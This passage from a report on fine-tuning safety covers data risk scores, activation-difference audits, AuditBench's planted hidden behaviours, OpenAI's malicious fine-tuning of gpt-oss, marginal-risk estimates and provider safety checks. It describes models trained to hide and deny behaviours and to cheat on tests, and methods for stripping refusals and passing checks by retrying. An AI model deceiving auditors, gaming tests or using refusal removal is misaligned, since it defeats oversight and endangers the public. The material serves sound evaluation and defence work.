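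Further tests showed that this happened mainly when the request came with a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. With such an instruction, the 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers 7.6% of the time, while the version before this stage almost never did. Nobody had planned this; an automated process had sometimes marked the harmful answer in a pair as the better one. Standard safety tests would probably miss the behaviour because they make harmful requests without formatting instructions.

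To check the cause, Xiao and Aranguri removed the 30,000 pairs that best matched the behaviour and trained the model again. Its rate of harmful answers fell to 2.9%, a reduction of 63%. Removing 30,000 random pairs lowered it only to 6.7%.

A simpler method, having a language model rate the pairs for toxicity, did nearly as well at this second step. Removing the 30,000 pairs it rated worst brought the rate to 3.6%. Removing only 3,000 worked better with the toxicity ratings (3.5%) than with the activations (5.1%). Ranking all the data cost about $500 with the language model and $30 with activations. Using the activations therefore helped mainly in discovering the problem, though it was also cheaper. A person still had to look through the groups and recognise which one mattered, and the evidence comes from one family of models.

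### Risk scores from changes in the weights

Wang and colleagues, who had tracked how harmless training data moved a model's weights in a harmful direction, used the same idea in May 2026 to score individual examples. The inputs are the training data, the starting model's weights, and two reference datasets, one harmful and one safe. The method has three steps:

1. Train one copy of the model on the harmful data and another on the safe data, and record the direction in which the weights of each copy move.
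2. For each training example z, calculate the change in the weights that a single training step on it would cause.
3. Measure how far that change points in the harmful direction, and subtract how far it points in the safe one.

With ΔW for the change in one table of weights, and D and S for the harmful and safe directions, each scaled to length 1, the score is

risk(z) = Σ ⟨ΔW(z) / ‖ΔW(z)‖, D − S⟩

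where the sum runs over all the tables that the adapter changes. Dividing by the size of the change prevents examples with short answers from scoring high merely because they cause larger changes.

To test the scores, the team drew five groups of 1,000 examples from a dataset, ranging from the riskiest to the safest, and trained a separate model on each. For Qwen3-8B trained on Dolly examples, the harmful-response rates were 71.3%, 29.5%, 10.2%, 7.3% and 2.6%. The rates fell in the expected order in 10 of 12 combinations of model, dataset and harmful reference data. The earlier method by He and colleagues that compares training steps got the order right in one of six cases, and their method that compares internal states got it right in none.

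Scores calculated on Qwen3-8B also ranked the data correctly for the versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so a developer can calculate them on a small model before tuning a larger one. They also put the groups in the right order for Llama-3.1-8B, but that model still answered 28% of harmful requests after being tuned on the safest group. The scores only show which examples are riskier than others, so even the group ranked safest may still be unsafe.

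The method also depends on which version of the model is used to calculate the scores. When the team used a version whose safety reacted little to changes in its weights, the harmful-response rate for the riskiest group fell from 71.3% to 38.4%, and the groups' rates no longer followed the order of their scores. Finding a suitable version takes additional training runs and tests. The harmful-response rates are also higher than a developer should expect, because the team made ten passes over the data with a learning rate chosen to cause more damage. In these experiments, the team trained on each group separately rather than removing the riskiest examples and training on the rest.

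### Differences in activations

An assessor without the training data can still compare the two models' activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that this often reveals what a model learned from. The inputs are both models and 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text. At each of the first five tokens, the assessor calculates the average difference in a middle layer:

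δ = mean(activations of the tuned model − activations of the starting model)

One way to read δ is to translate it into the words it most resembles. Another is to add a multiple of it to the tuned model's activations while the model answers ordinary prompts, which exaggerates whatever the training added. When the team did this to a model tuned on risky financial advice and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about high-growth stocks.

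The team gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to the two models. The agent identified the general subject or aim of the training for 91% of 33 models. An agent without the results did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts. The first agent also recognised the model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

These results are for narrow training, where every example shares a subject. Minder and colleagues think the trace appears because the model becomes biased toward that subject in every context. When they mixed in one unrelated text for every ten training examples, the trace became much weaker. With equal amounts, the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject. Broad chat training left little or no trace. An agent can also identify the subject without noticing the harm. For the six models trained on bad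 medical or financial advice or on extreme sports, naming the subject was enough for a passing grade. Without sending any prompts, the agent reliably noticed something wrong in only three of them.

In *CANARY*, Parekh (2026) claims to have a much more sensitive test. It runs 10 to 30 prompts through both models, uses a sparse autoencoder (which separates activations into recognisable features) to filter out changes in style, and measures the size of the remaining difference. Parekh reports that this score perfectly separated clean models from models with 1% harmful medical advice in their training data, whereas the method he used to search the models' answers found nothing below 7.5%.

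Other researchers need to confirm the claim, which comes from a single-author preprint whose main tests used a model with only 0.5 billion parameters. Parekh tested four models, the largest with about 2 billion parameters, and one did noticeably worse. All the harmful data were medical advice, and the harmless comparisons were a change of persona and random text. To set a threshold, the assessor also needs scores from models known to be clean. The stated false positive rate of under 2.5% follows from how Parekh sets that threshold and was not measured on many ordinary models. At 2.5%, the service in the earlier example would get 250 false alarms.

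### Planted behaviours as a benchmark

The inventors of most of these methods designed their own tests. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a common test in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour when asked. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model without seeing its training data and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

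| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second model writes varied openings for the tested model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| A second model helps to make the tested model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A second model writes the first words of the tested model's answers | 51.6% |
| Adding an "honesty" direction to the activations | 22.3% |

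Tools that examine activations raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% for one group of models trained on documents describing the behaviour, but made almost no difference for comparable models trained on example conversations. Half of those conversations were ordinary, which may have made the traces less clear, much as mixing did in Minder and colleagues' experiments. On the models hardest to audit, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

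The tool often produced the right evidence, but the agent did not use it well. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing answers that fit only the test cases. The sparse autoencoder picked out features about competitive programming, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles. The honesty direction made models report faults they did not have, so the agent followed false leads.

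Every model in *AuditBench* has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark does not measure false positives. Its 58% is therefore not comparable with the 56.2% in Egler and colleagues' study. Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than ones that develop by accident.

A small team may not need tools that examine a model's internals. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of finding unexpected differences between models: having a language model describe them in plain words, and using a sparse autoencoder to pick out features that differ. The two performed about equally well, and the plain descriptions were usually more general.

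### Who can use which method

The methods need different kinds of access, and the people who most need to check a model often have the least.

| Assessor | Access to the two models | Training data | Methods available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer tuning an open-weight model | Weights of both | Yes | All |
| Fine-tuning service | Weights of both | Yes | All |
| Customer of a fine-tuning service | Answers only | Yes | Auditing agent; data scores calculated on another model |
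| Model hub, or anyone who downloads a model | Weights, if the starting model is known and open | Rarely | Activation differences; agents that query the models |
| User of someone else's hosted chatbot | Answers of the tuned model only | No | Agents that query the model |

A customer who tunes a commercial model could calculate risk scores for their data on an open-weight model instead, but Wang and colleagues tested such transfers only between open-weight models.

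A hub doesn't have the training data, which is the agent's best source of clues. When Egler and colleagues' agent could only query the original and fine-tuned models, it caught 1.4% of the harmful fine-tunes at a 1% false positive rate. The hub can also run a standard benchmark, and it can compare the two models' activations without the training data. This comparison doesn't require the exact starting model. Minder and colleagues got similar results for ten models when they compared each with an earlier version from before chat training.

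Some uploaders list their training data, but a hub can't easily confirm that the list is complete. Activation differences could provide a partial check. If a listing describes a recipe assistant but the differences suggest financial advice, the hub can ask the uploader about the mismatch. The hub learns very little if the differences don't suggest any particular topic, because the training may have been broad or mixed.

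## Testing the worst case and the added risk

An audit examines a model as its developer trained it. But people who download an open-weight model can retrain it to remove its refusals or add new skills. So before releasing one, a developer needs to know how capable the model becomes when somebody retrains it for misuse, and how much this adds to what people can already do with other models.

### Why the published version is a poor guide

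In 2025 OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it was about to release, on long written questions about creating biological threats. The version meant for release scored 0 because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained the model not to refuse and trained it further in biology, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. The score of 0 reflected only the refusals, which a competent attacker can remove.

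Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at the research group FAR.AI call this difference the safety gap. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, estimate a model's usable dangerous ability as

E = accuracy × compliance

and the safety gap as E after removing the safeguards minus E before. Accuracy comes from nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. Compliance is the rate at which the model answers openly dangerous requests, of which the toolkit has 1,111. Suppose a model gets 70% of the knowledge questions right and complies with 5% of the dangerous requests, so that E is 0.035. If retraining raises compliance to 95% and leaves accuracy unchanged, E rises to 0.665.

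In tests on Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, the gap grew with model size, probably because larger models contain more knowledge for refusals to withhold. For the Llama models, training on 51 harmful examples was enough to produce the gap. The measure is crude because each question has four options, so a model that answered every question without any relevant knowledge would still score about 0.25. Dombrowski and colleagues would prefer to use realistic dangerous requests with expert answers, but publishing such a collection could help attackers.

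The toolkit removes safeguards without trying to teach the model anything new. A well-funded attacker could do both.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

In worst-case fine-tuning, a developer trains a model for the feared misuse before release and measures how capable it becomes. OpenAI calls this malicious fine-tuning. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company did it with gpt-oss-120b.

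OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software, relevant data and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. The team first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without making the model less capable. It then trained the model in biology, using specialist data and teaching it to use a web browser better, and in cybersecurity, using 264 competition-style hacking puzzles in which the solver has to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI also tracks whether models can improve AI systems themselves, but left this out because gpt-oss was far from the level of concern and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

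The comparison models were three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, High means a model gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

| Retrained gpt-oss compared with | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| The published version | Much better on several tests, partly because it no longer refused | Slightly better on the hardest puzzles, within the margin of error |
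| o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's four tests, worse on the other three | Worse on puzzles; neither could break into simulated networks without hints |
| Other open-weight models | Generally the best, mostly by small margins | Not compared |

On four further biology tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, the retrained model on average did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. The finding that gpt-oss stayed below o3 therefore holds for OpenAI's own tests but not for every test.

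The cybersecurity training helped little because the model had never refused those tasks and mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on promising approaches. Repeated attempts helped more. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would solve 75% of the professional-level puzzles if it had 367 tries at each. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

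According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either area. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, because on most tests at least one existing open model came close. Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to release, along with threat models and available safeguards.

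### What the test left out

OpenAI did not retrain the rival open models, which would probably have improved too. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, so it mostly strengthens the conclusion that the release added little. The comparison with o3 has the opposite bias. The team used a version of o3 without refusals to represent the most an attacker could get out of a closed model by tricking it. The public had no access to that version, so treating it as an existing alternative understates what gpt-oss added.

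Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools simple, so a determined attacker might make the model more capable than they did. Most of the biology tests were harmless stand-ins for steps in making a weapon, so the scores only indirectly measure how much the model would help in a real attack.

The most detailed outside criticism comes from METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and reviewed the method before the release. It made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine, but the totals in METR's table come to eight. METR considered five of its six most urgent recommendations implemented. These included retesting with a corrected benchmark and reporting how much of the model's failure was due to refusals.

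The sixth was to state clearly what result would count as High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not disclose them, its reasoning for them or how it had registered them. This is a serious weakness because outsiders can see that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests but can't check how far either model was from the level at which OpenAI would have withheld it.

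The review was narrow. METR's recommendations had to be feasible within 14 business days, and it did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement and removed a reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request, though it says its conclusions did not change. It also did not consider actors with more resources than OpenAI's imagined attacker, such as a biology company that heavily retrains the model for legitimate work and then publishes the result. That case matters a great deal when assessing fine-tuned models, because anyone who downloaded the company's version would start from a much more capable model than OpenAI's original.

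### Later open-weight releases

Few developers have publicly followed OpenAI's example. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3. Only the documentation for gpt-oss reported tests of the model after deliberate tampering. The other developers may have run such tests without publishing them.

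Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, in August 2026. The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta said it had evaluated the model against its own framework for assessing open-weight models before release. NVIDIA's summary lists safety evaluations of content, information flows, catastrophic risk and the model's conduct as an agent. Neither account mentions retraining the model for misuse.

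Muse Spark Open, a much larger Meta model, followed on 15 October. It received extra safety training to make it harder to misuse without outside guardrails, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open*. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* found the remaining risks acceptable for Muse Spark as deployed within Meta AI, the company's assistant. That finding doesn't automatically apply to the open version, because Meta can't monitor or restrict its use. Worst-case fine-tuning is also meant to remove this kind of safety training, so the training's value depends on how well it survives.

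### Marginal risk

A simple formula for marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what existing tools already allow, is

R = N × m × (s₁ − s₀) × H

where N is the number of people the release reaches, m the share of them who would misuse the model, s₁ their chance of success with it, s₀ their chance with the best alternative, and H the average harm of each success.

Suppose 20,000 people can use a new model and 1% of them would use it for fraud. Each of those 200 has a 25% chance of defrauding somebody with the new model and a 20% chance with the best existing one, and the average loss is £2,000. The release then adds ten frauds and £20,000 of losses. Without the subtraction, the estimate would be 50 frauds and £100,000, most of which would have happened anyway. (These numbers are invented.)

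The choice of what to compare a model with matters most for fine-tuned models. Someone who tunes an open-weight model and publishes the result should remove the refusals from both the tuned model and the starting model before comparing them, because an attacker can already download the starting model and remove its refusals. Fine-tuning that only weakened the refusals saves a determined attacker an easy step and adds little to the chance of success, but it may add a lot if it taught the model new skills or restored knowledge that the original developer had left out.

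The formula covers only deliberate misuse. It leaves out harm to a teenager whose study aid gives her extreme dieting advice when she asks for it, because she isn't looking for the most capable model available. A developer has to estimate such harm separately, and should do so by comparing the fine-tuned model with the starting model as published.

### Estimating the factors

Estimates of N usually start from download counts. gpt-oss-120b had more than three million monthly downloads from Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote. But one person or automated system can download a model many times, and many people use a model through someone else's website without downloading it. Before a release, the developer can only extrapolate from similar models. The estimate could easily be several times too high or too low, though it probably won't be off by a factor of thousands.

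The value of H depends on the kind of harm. Police and bank records give average losses from fraud. No comparable figure exists for a sexual image of a classmate, and the harm of a released pathogen could range from a few illnesses to a pandemic. An assessor can use a range for H, or leave it out and compare only the number of incidents of the same kind.

A trial can measure s₁ − s₀ directly. One group attempts a task with the new model, another attempts it with the best alternative, and the difference in success rates is the estimate. The persuasion trials described earlier used this design to measure changes of opinion. Benchmark comparisons like OpenAI's are cheaper, but they measure only the model's performance, not that of a person using it.

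For severe harms, the hardest factor to estimate is m, the share of users who would misuse the model. Surveys of published applications provide some evidence about common abuses, although the two counts described earlier differed widely, but there is almost nothing to count for mass-casualty weapons. If a million people can use a model, a share of one in 100,000 means ten would-be attackers, and a share of one in ten million means probably none. No survey could distinguish between these shares, but the first makes the estimated risk 100 times higher than the second.

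This is a good reason to concentrate on s₁ − s₀. If the new model gives attackers no advantage over the best alternative, the marginal risk is close to zero whatever m is. When a developer compares two versions of a model that would reach the same people, N and m are the same for both, so the developer can compare them on s₁ − s₀ alone. But when the advantage is real and the possible harm is very large, uncertainty about m makes any single figure for the total risk misleading, and the developer should report a range.

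The formula also treats all misusers alike, though a model might help novices a great deal and experts hardly at all, or the reverse. An assessor who has the data can avoid this by calculating the product for each group and adding the results.

### A laboratory trial with novices

The largest public trial of AI help with laboratory work shows that even the most measurable factor is hard to measure. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Participants worked without teachers in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks modelled building a virus from a known genetic sequence, but they did not have to obtain materials or set up a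 laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

The main outcome was completing the three central tasks, which four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did. The ratio of the AI group's rate to the internet group's was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. In the formula, s₁ − s₀ was about −1.4 percentage points, with a rough interval from −9 to +6.

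The trial was too small because the tasks proved harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. Given the rate they saw in the internet group, they would have needed about 320 people per group to reliably detect a doubling, by a standard calculation. That is four times as many as they had.

Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the team monitored across the last four tasks. After seeing how few people had finished, the team decided to run an analysis that combined all the tasks. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Together, the results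 best support a modest benefit or none on average for novices, though a large effect on the whole process is still possible.

Participants often struggled to get correct answers from the models. When participants had to choose DNA fragments, the models frequently gave wrong sequences, and people without training could not spot the errors. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Heavier AI use did not predict success at growing cells, the only task for which the team could check this.

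The trial used the models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offered in mid-2025, with safety classifiers switched off. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, and people are becoming better at using them. Hong and colleagues say the result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. The comparison group had no AI at all, so the trial estimates what AI in general adds for a novice. Before releasing a new open-weight model, a developer needs to know its marginal risk, and measuring that would require a comparison group with access to the best existing models.

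### A baseline that rises with every release

A well-known flaw of marginal risk as a test for releases is that small increases add up. Open-weight models can't be withdrawn, so each one becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose attackers using the best open model succeed 5% of the time, and each new release raises that by one percentage point. Every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, but after ten releases the success rate has tripled to 15%. Wallace and colleagues warn of this themselves and say that developers should also consider absolute risk.

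One reply is that restraint by a single developer prevents little harm if a rival will soon publish an equally capable model. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only 6 to 12 months, which gives this argument some force. But every developer can make the same argument about the others, so it would justify all of their releases. Delaying release by several months can also help if others use the time to prepare.

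Another reply is that open models also help defenders, so total harm may not rise with attackers' abilities. Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents breached its systems in July 2026. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face's Clément Delangue believes the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated and argues that ransomware criminals can change tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. They may both be right, but about different harms. A software company can use a model to find and fix its own flaws, but a woman whose face appears in an adapter gains no comparable protection from having access to it.

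The most practical answer is to set an absolute limit alongside the marginal one. The developer decides in advance what level of ability it will not release, and keeps to that level even if other open models have already reached it. OpenAI's High threshold could serve as this limit for gpt-oss and its successors. However, a developer can quietly move a limit that outsiders can't see. Developers can also compare each new model with those available on a fixed date, as well as with the latest rival. This would show the accumulated rise, which a comparison with the latest rival alone misses.

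### Whether safeguards last

Worst-case testing would matter less if developers could build safeguards that survive retraining, but so far they have had little success. Casper and colleagues report that dozens of training steps are typically enough to undo both safety training and "unlearning", which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. Researchers who propose new defences often say they withstand thousands of harmful examples, but when other researchers attack these defences, the best last only several hundred steps.

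Part of the discrepancy comes from how people test defences. An attack's settings, such as its learning rate, strongly affect whether it works, and a defence that stops one attack can fail against a slightly different one. Qi et al. (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, warn that such evaluations can easily make safeguards look more durable than they are. They advise developers to limit their claims to the attacks they have tested.

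Teaching a model knowledge that was left out of its training data is harder than removing its refusals, but how much harder varies. Leaving out an entire scientific field seems to work best, and some models built this way have resisted thousands of steps of retraining. Casper and colleagues caution that thousands of steps may still take only minutes and cost tens of dollars if the attacker has suitable data. Filtering out narrower subjects has worked less well. Wei, Siegel and Henderson (2025), in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, report that 50 steps, or less than an hour on one graphics card, restored the targeted ability in the DNA model Evo 2.

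OpenAI tried a milder version with gpt-oss. Besides filtering out hazardous material, it roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. The model still did as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not made that cut. Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers might therefore gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology text. They also say that adding the filtered documents back might make the model more dangerous, but they did not test this.

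Keeping a language model from learning about biological threats may not be enough to prevent misuse, even if the gap in its knowledge lasts. Research cited by Casper and colleagues found that such a model can still answer questions about these threats when someone gives it a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. Many models can now search the web for such documents themselves. Nobody has properly compared how much models with and without the background knowledge can achieve on complex real tasks when both have search tools.

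Most durability tests also cover only fine-tuning. People can also weaken safeguards by pruning a model's weights, merging it with another model or compressing it, and hobbyists routinely merge and compress models for ordinary reasons. Casper and colleagues found no standard set of tests that covers all these changes, and they consider it unclear how much the difficulty of obtaining harmful training data hinders attackers. Until somebody measures these things, a developer who publishes weights should assume that others can remove the safeguards, and should estimate s₁ from the model without them.

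## What fine-tuning services and model hubs check

Companies that fine-tune models for customers test each model before the customer can use it. Model hubs rely mainly on what uploaders write about their models and on complaints from other users. Neither approach covers most of the harms described so far, because the companies test for a short list of harmful content and uploaders' descriptions often leave out important information.

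### OpenAI's test of each tuned model

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, lists 13 categories in which the company tests every model after training.

| Subject | Categories |
|---|---|
| Abuse | Hate; hate with threats; harassment with threats |
| Violence and self-harm | Violence; instructions for self-harm; statements of intent to self-harm |
| Sex | Sexual content; sexual content involving minors |
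| Crime and ideology | Instructions for illicit acts; praise or help for ideologies that OpenAI's policies forbid |
| Advice and data | Advice that breaks OpenAI's policies; sensitive data; highly sensitive data |

Each category has its own pass threshold. If too many answers in one category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category failed. The guide gives no figures for the thresholds or the number of prompts, so a customer whose model passes doesn't know by how much.

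The published definitions leave odd gaps. OpenAI classes abuse of a religion or an ethnic group as hate, and abuse of anyone else, such as chess players, as harassment. But the list includes harassment only when it comes with violence or serious harm. Under these definitions, a model fine-tuned to insult chess players without threatening them would pass.

Customers posted error messages in *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error* showing that the test is called "refusals_v3" internally and runs one category at a time. The name suggests that OpenAI sends the model harmful requests and counts how many it fails to refuse, much as in HEx-PHI. That would be the right kind of test for a model whose refusals have weakened by accident. But OpenAI appears to judge only the finished model, without comparing it with the starting model. If the limit in a category were 5%, a model whose harmful-response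 rate had risen from 0.5% to 4.5% would pass.

OpenAI also checks the training file before starting the job. The guide's safety section doesn't describe this check, but customers regularly quote the message they get when a file fails.

After release, OpenAI can watch how customers use the model, because the weights stay on its servers. OpenAI said in *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) that it continuously runs automated safety tests on fine-tuned models and monitors their use. Its later page, *Safety checks*, describes monitoring in more detail, but for GPT-5 and newer models. OpenAI sorts requests to those models by risk, warns organisations that repeatedly make high-risk ones, and cuts off those that continue, usually after seven days. The supervised fine-tuning guide covers only the GPT-4.1 family, so customers can't assume that their tuned models get the same treatment.

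The guide tells customers to run their own tests as well. OpenAI's own tool for running them is currently scheduled to close on 30 November 2026, and customers have to move their tests to another product, Promptfoo.

### Microsoft's two stages

Microsoft sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. When it introduced its checks in May 2024, it said that customers worried about accidentally removing a model's safeguards (AliciaFrame, 2024, *Announcing Fine Tuning for GPT-4, AI Studio Support, and API improvements*). Microsoft meant the checks to address this as well as deliberate misuse.

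Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* sets out the procedure:

1. Before training, Microsoft scans the data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds such content above a set severity, the job fails.
2. After training, an automated system holds simulated conversations with the model and looks for the same four kinds of content in its answers. If the share of harmful answers is above the acceptable rate, the customer can't deploy the model.

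Customers can't change the thresholds, even if they have arranged looser or stricter content filters for their other work. Microsoft names the categories that caused a failure but stores only whether the model can be deployed. A developer therefore can't use the result to compare the model with its starting model or an earlier version.

The second stage may work like Microsoft's general safety-testing tool. The fine-tuning check and the tool both use Microsoft's built-in safety metrics, though the company does not say that the two procedures are identical. Microsoft says that in the general tool, one GPT-4o model writes hostile prompts for the customer's application and another labels the replies by severity. The result is a defect rate, the share of replies with undesirable content.

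A customer whose model fails the test pays nothing for the training run and can revise the data and try again. This is fair to people with harmless data, but it also gives a harmful model more chances to pass by luck. If a harmful model has a 20% chance of passing each time and the attempts are independent, the chance that it passes at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Limiting retries, or testing later attempts with more prompts, would reduce this problem.

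Microsoft tells customers to run a tuned chat model with the same system prompt they used in training, because otherwise it may not perform as expected. Some models misbehave only with their training prompt, so a safety test without it would miss the conditions in which customers use the model. Microsoft doesn't specify which prompt its test uses. It also lets customers put a model into service automatically when training ends. Developers who choose this option have no time to run their own tests, so Microsoft's test, which covers four categories, is the only check before people start using the model.

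### Harms outside the categories

The table compares these checks with the kinds of harm described in earlier sections. Its entries are inferred from the published categories because neither company publishes its test prompts.

| Harm | Check of the data | Test of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless data weakens refusals | Nothing to find | Can catch it in the listed categories, if the rate exceeds the threshold |
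| Narrow flawed data causes broad misbehaviour | Unlikely to flag insecure code or subtly wrong advice | Likely to miss it if the test contains only harmful requests |
| The model misbehaves only in certain contexts | Unlikely to reveal the context | Misses it unless the prompts recreate the context |
| Number lists pass on a hidden trait | Nothing to find | Depends on the trait |
| The model persuades, flatters or has a political slant | No category | No category |
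| A useful skill also helps criminals | Flags only examples that look harmful | OpenAI covers open requests for illicit help; Microsoft has no such category |

The last row is a serious gap in Microsoft's list. When Qi and colleagues tuned chatbots on everyday instructions, the models complied most often with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning. None of these clearly falls under violence, sex, hate or self-harm, so a model could stop refusing such requests and still pass all four of Microsoft's tests. OpenAI's "illicit" category probably covers fraud and malware, but political campaigning has no obvious place in its list either. Its "propaganda" category deals with forbidden ideologies, so it would not cover a flood of polite comments about fuel tax.

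Microsoft's page on its checks lists manipulation and human-like behaviour among the risks of fine-tuned models, but it includes no test for either. Cost may be part of the reason, since measuring persuasion takes a trial with many participants. The lack of a sycophancy test is harder to excuse, because one would cost much less to run.

Published research shows that some of these gaps are real. Researchers used OpenAI's service to train GPT-4o on insecure code and poisoned recipes, and GPT-4.1 on slanted economics answers. They could then question the resulting models freely, so OpenAI's checks at the time either passed the models or didn't apply to them. OpenAI may have tightened its checks since then, so it might treat the same data differently today.

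OpenAI's guide also recommends collecting good answers from a large model and training a smaller one on them, which has a known risk. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, the pair in OpenAI's example, presumably have different starting models, so subliminal learning between them is unlikely. Visible mistakes in the larger model's answers would still pass to the smaller one, and a content filter would not detect a wrong drug dose.

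### Harmless datasets that fail

Customers also complain that the checks block harmless jobs. In *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?*, the customer thomas11 describes a job that OpenAI blocked for harassment. The data was meant to teach the model a specialised programming language and, by his account, contained no negative words. He later heard from OpenAI's support system that the company had never charged him, because the job had failed.

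Fine-tuning services seem especially likely to reject political data. In the discussion *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, an academic reports that OpenAI rejected a file for training GPT-4o mini to classify political speech, although it had accepted the same task for GPT-3.5. OpenAI then rejected a public collection of tweets that other scientists use as a benchmark. Another customer had the same problem with election campaign emails.

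Many of these customers had followed OpenAI's advice to screen their data with its public moderation tool first. One removed the 17 examples out of 900 that the tool flagged, and the job still failed. The customer who started *Fine-tuning blocked* lowered the tool's threshold to 0.001 and found nothing to remove. Cohen (2024), who was fine-tuning on Azure, reports in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't* that he used OpenAI's tool to filter out some conversations and got the same rejection for violence as before. His data included scenes from films and television. The error message had a place for the offending lines, but it was empty.

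Results can also differ for the same training examples. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals , previously passed on*, a customer retrained GPT-4.1 mini on a dataset that had passed earlier, using the same seed and settings, but the new model failed. The dataset contained questions about data analysis and plans for answering them. A reply in the thread said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again. In *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs*, someone ran two jobs at once on the same examples, with the instructions labelled "system" in one and "developer" in the other. OpenAI blocked one job, while the other finished.

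We can't tell from these reports how often OpenAI or Microsoft makes such mistakes. People whose jobs go through have no reason to post, and outsiders haven't seen the datasets, some of which may have contained content that their owners overlooked or considered harmless. Judging by the reports, the companies' internal filters probably differ from the public moderation tool, so a dataset that passes that tool may still be rejected.

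Some false alarms are inevitable with 13 separate tests. If each category wrongly failed 1% of harmless models and the errors were independent, the share of harmless models that failed at least one category would be

1 − 0.99¹³ ≈ 12%

With Microsoft's four categories it would be about 4%. The 1% is invented, but the calculation shows how the rate rises as a check covers more kinds of harm. The same dataset might also pass one time and fail another, partly because fine-tuned models vary from one run to the next and a model close to a threshold can score on either side of it.

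Several customers asked OpenAI to show them which lines had failed. That would help honest developers a lot, but someone hiding harmful examples could use it to adjust them until they passed. Having a person review disputed rejections would be a sensible compromise. The academic with the political data had written to OpenAI's researcher access and safety teams and had no reply after a month.

### OpenAI closes its fine-tuning platform

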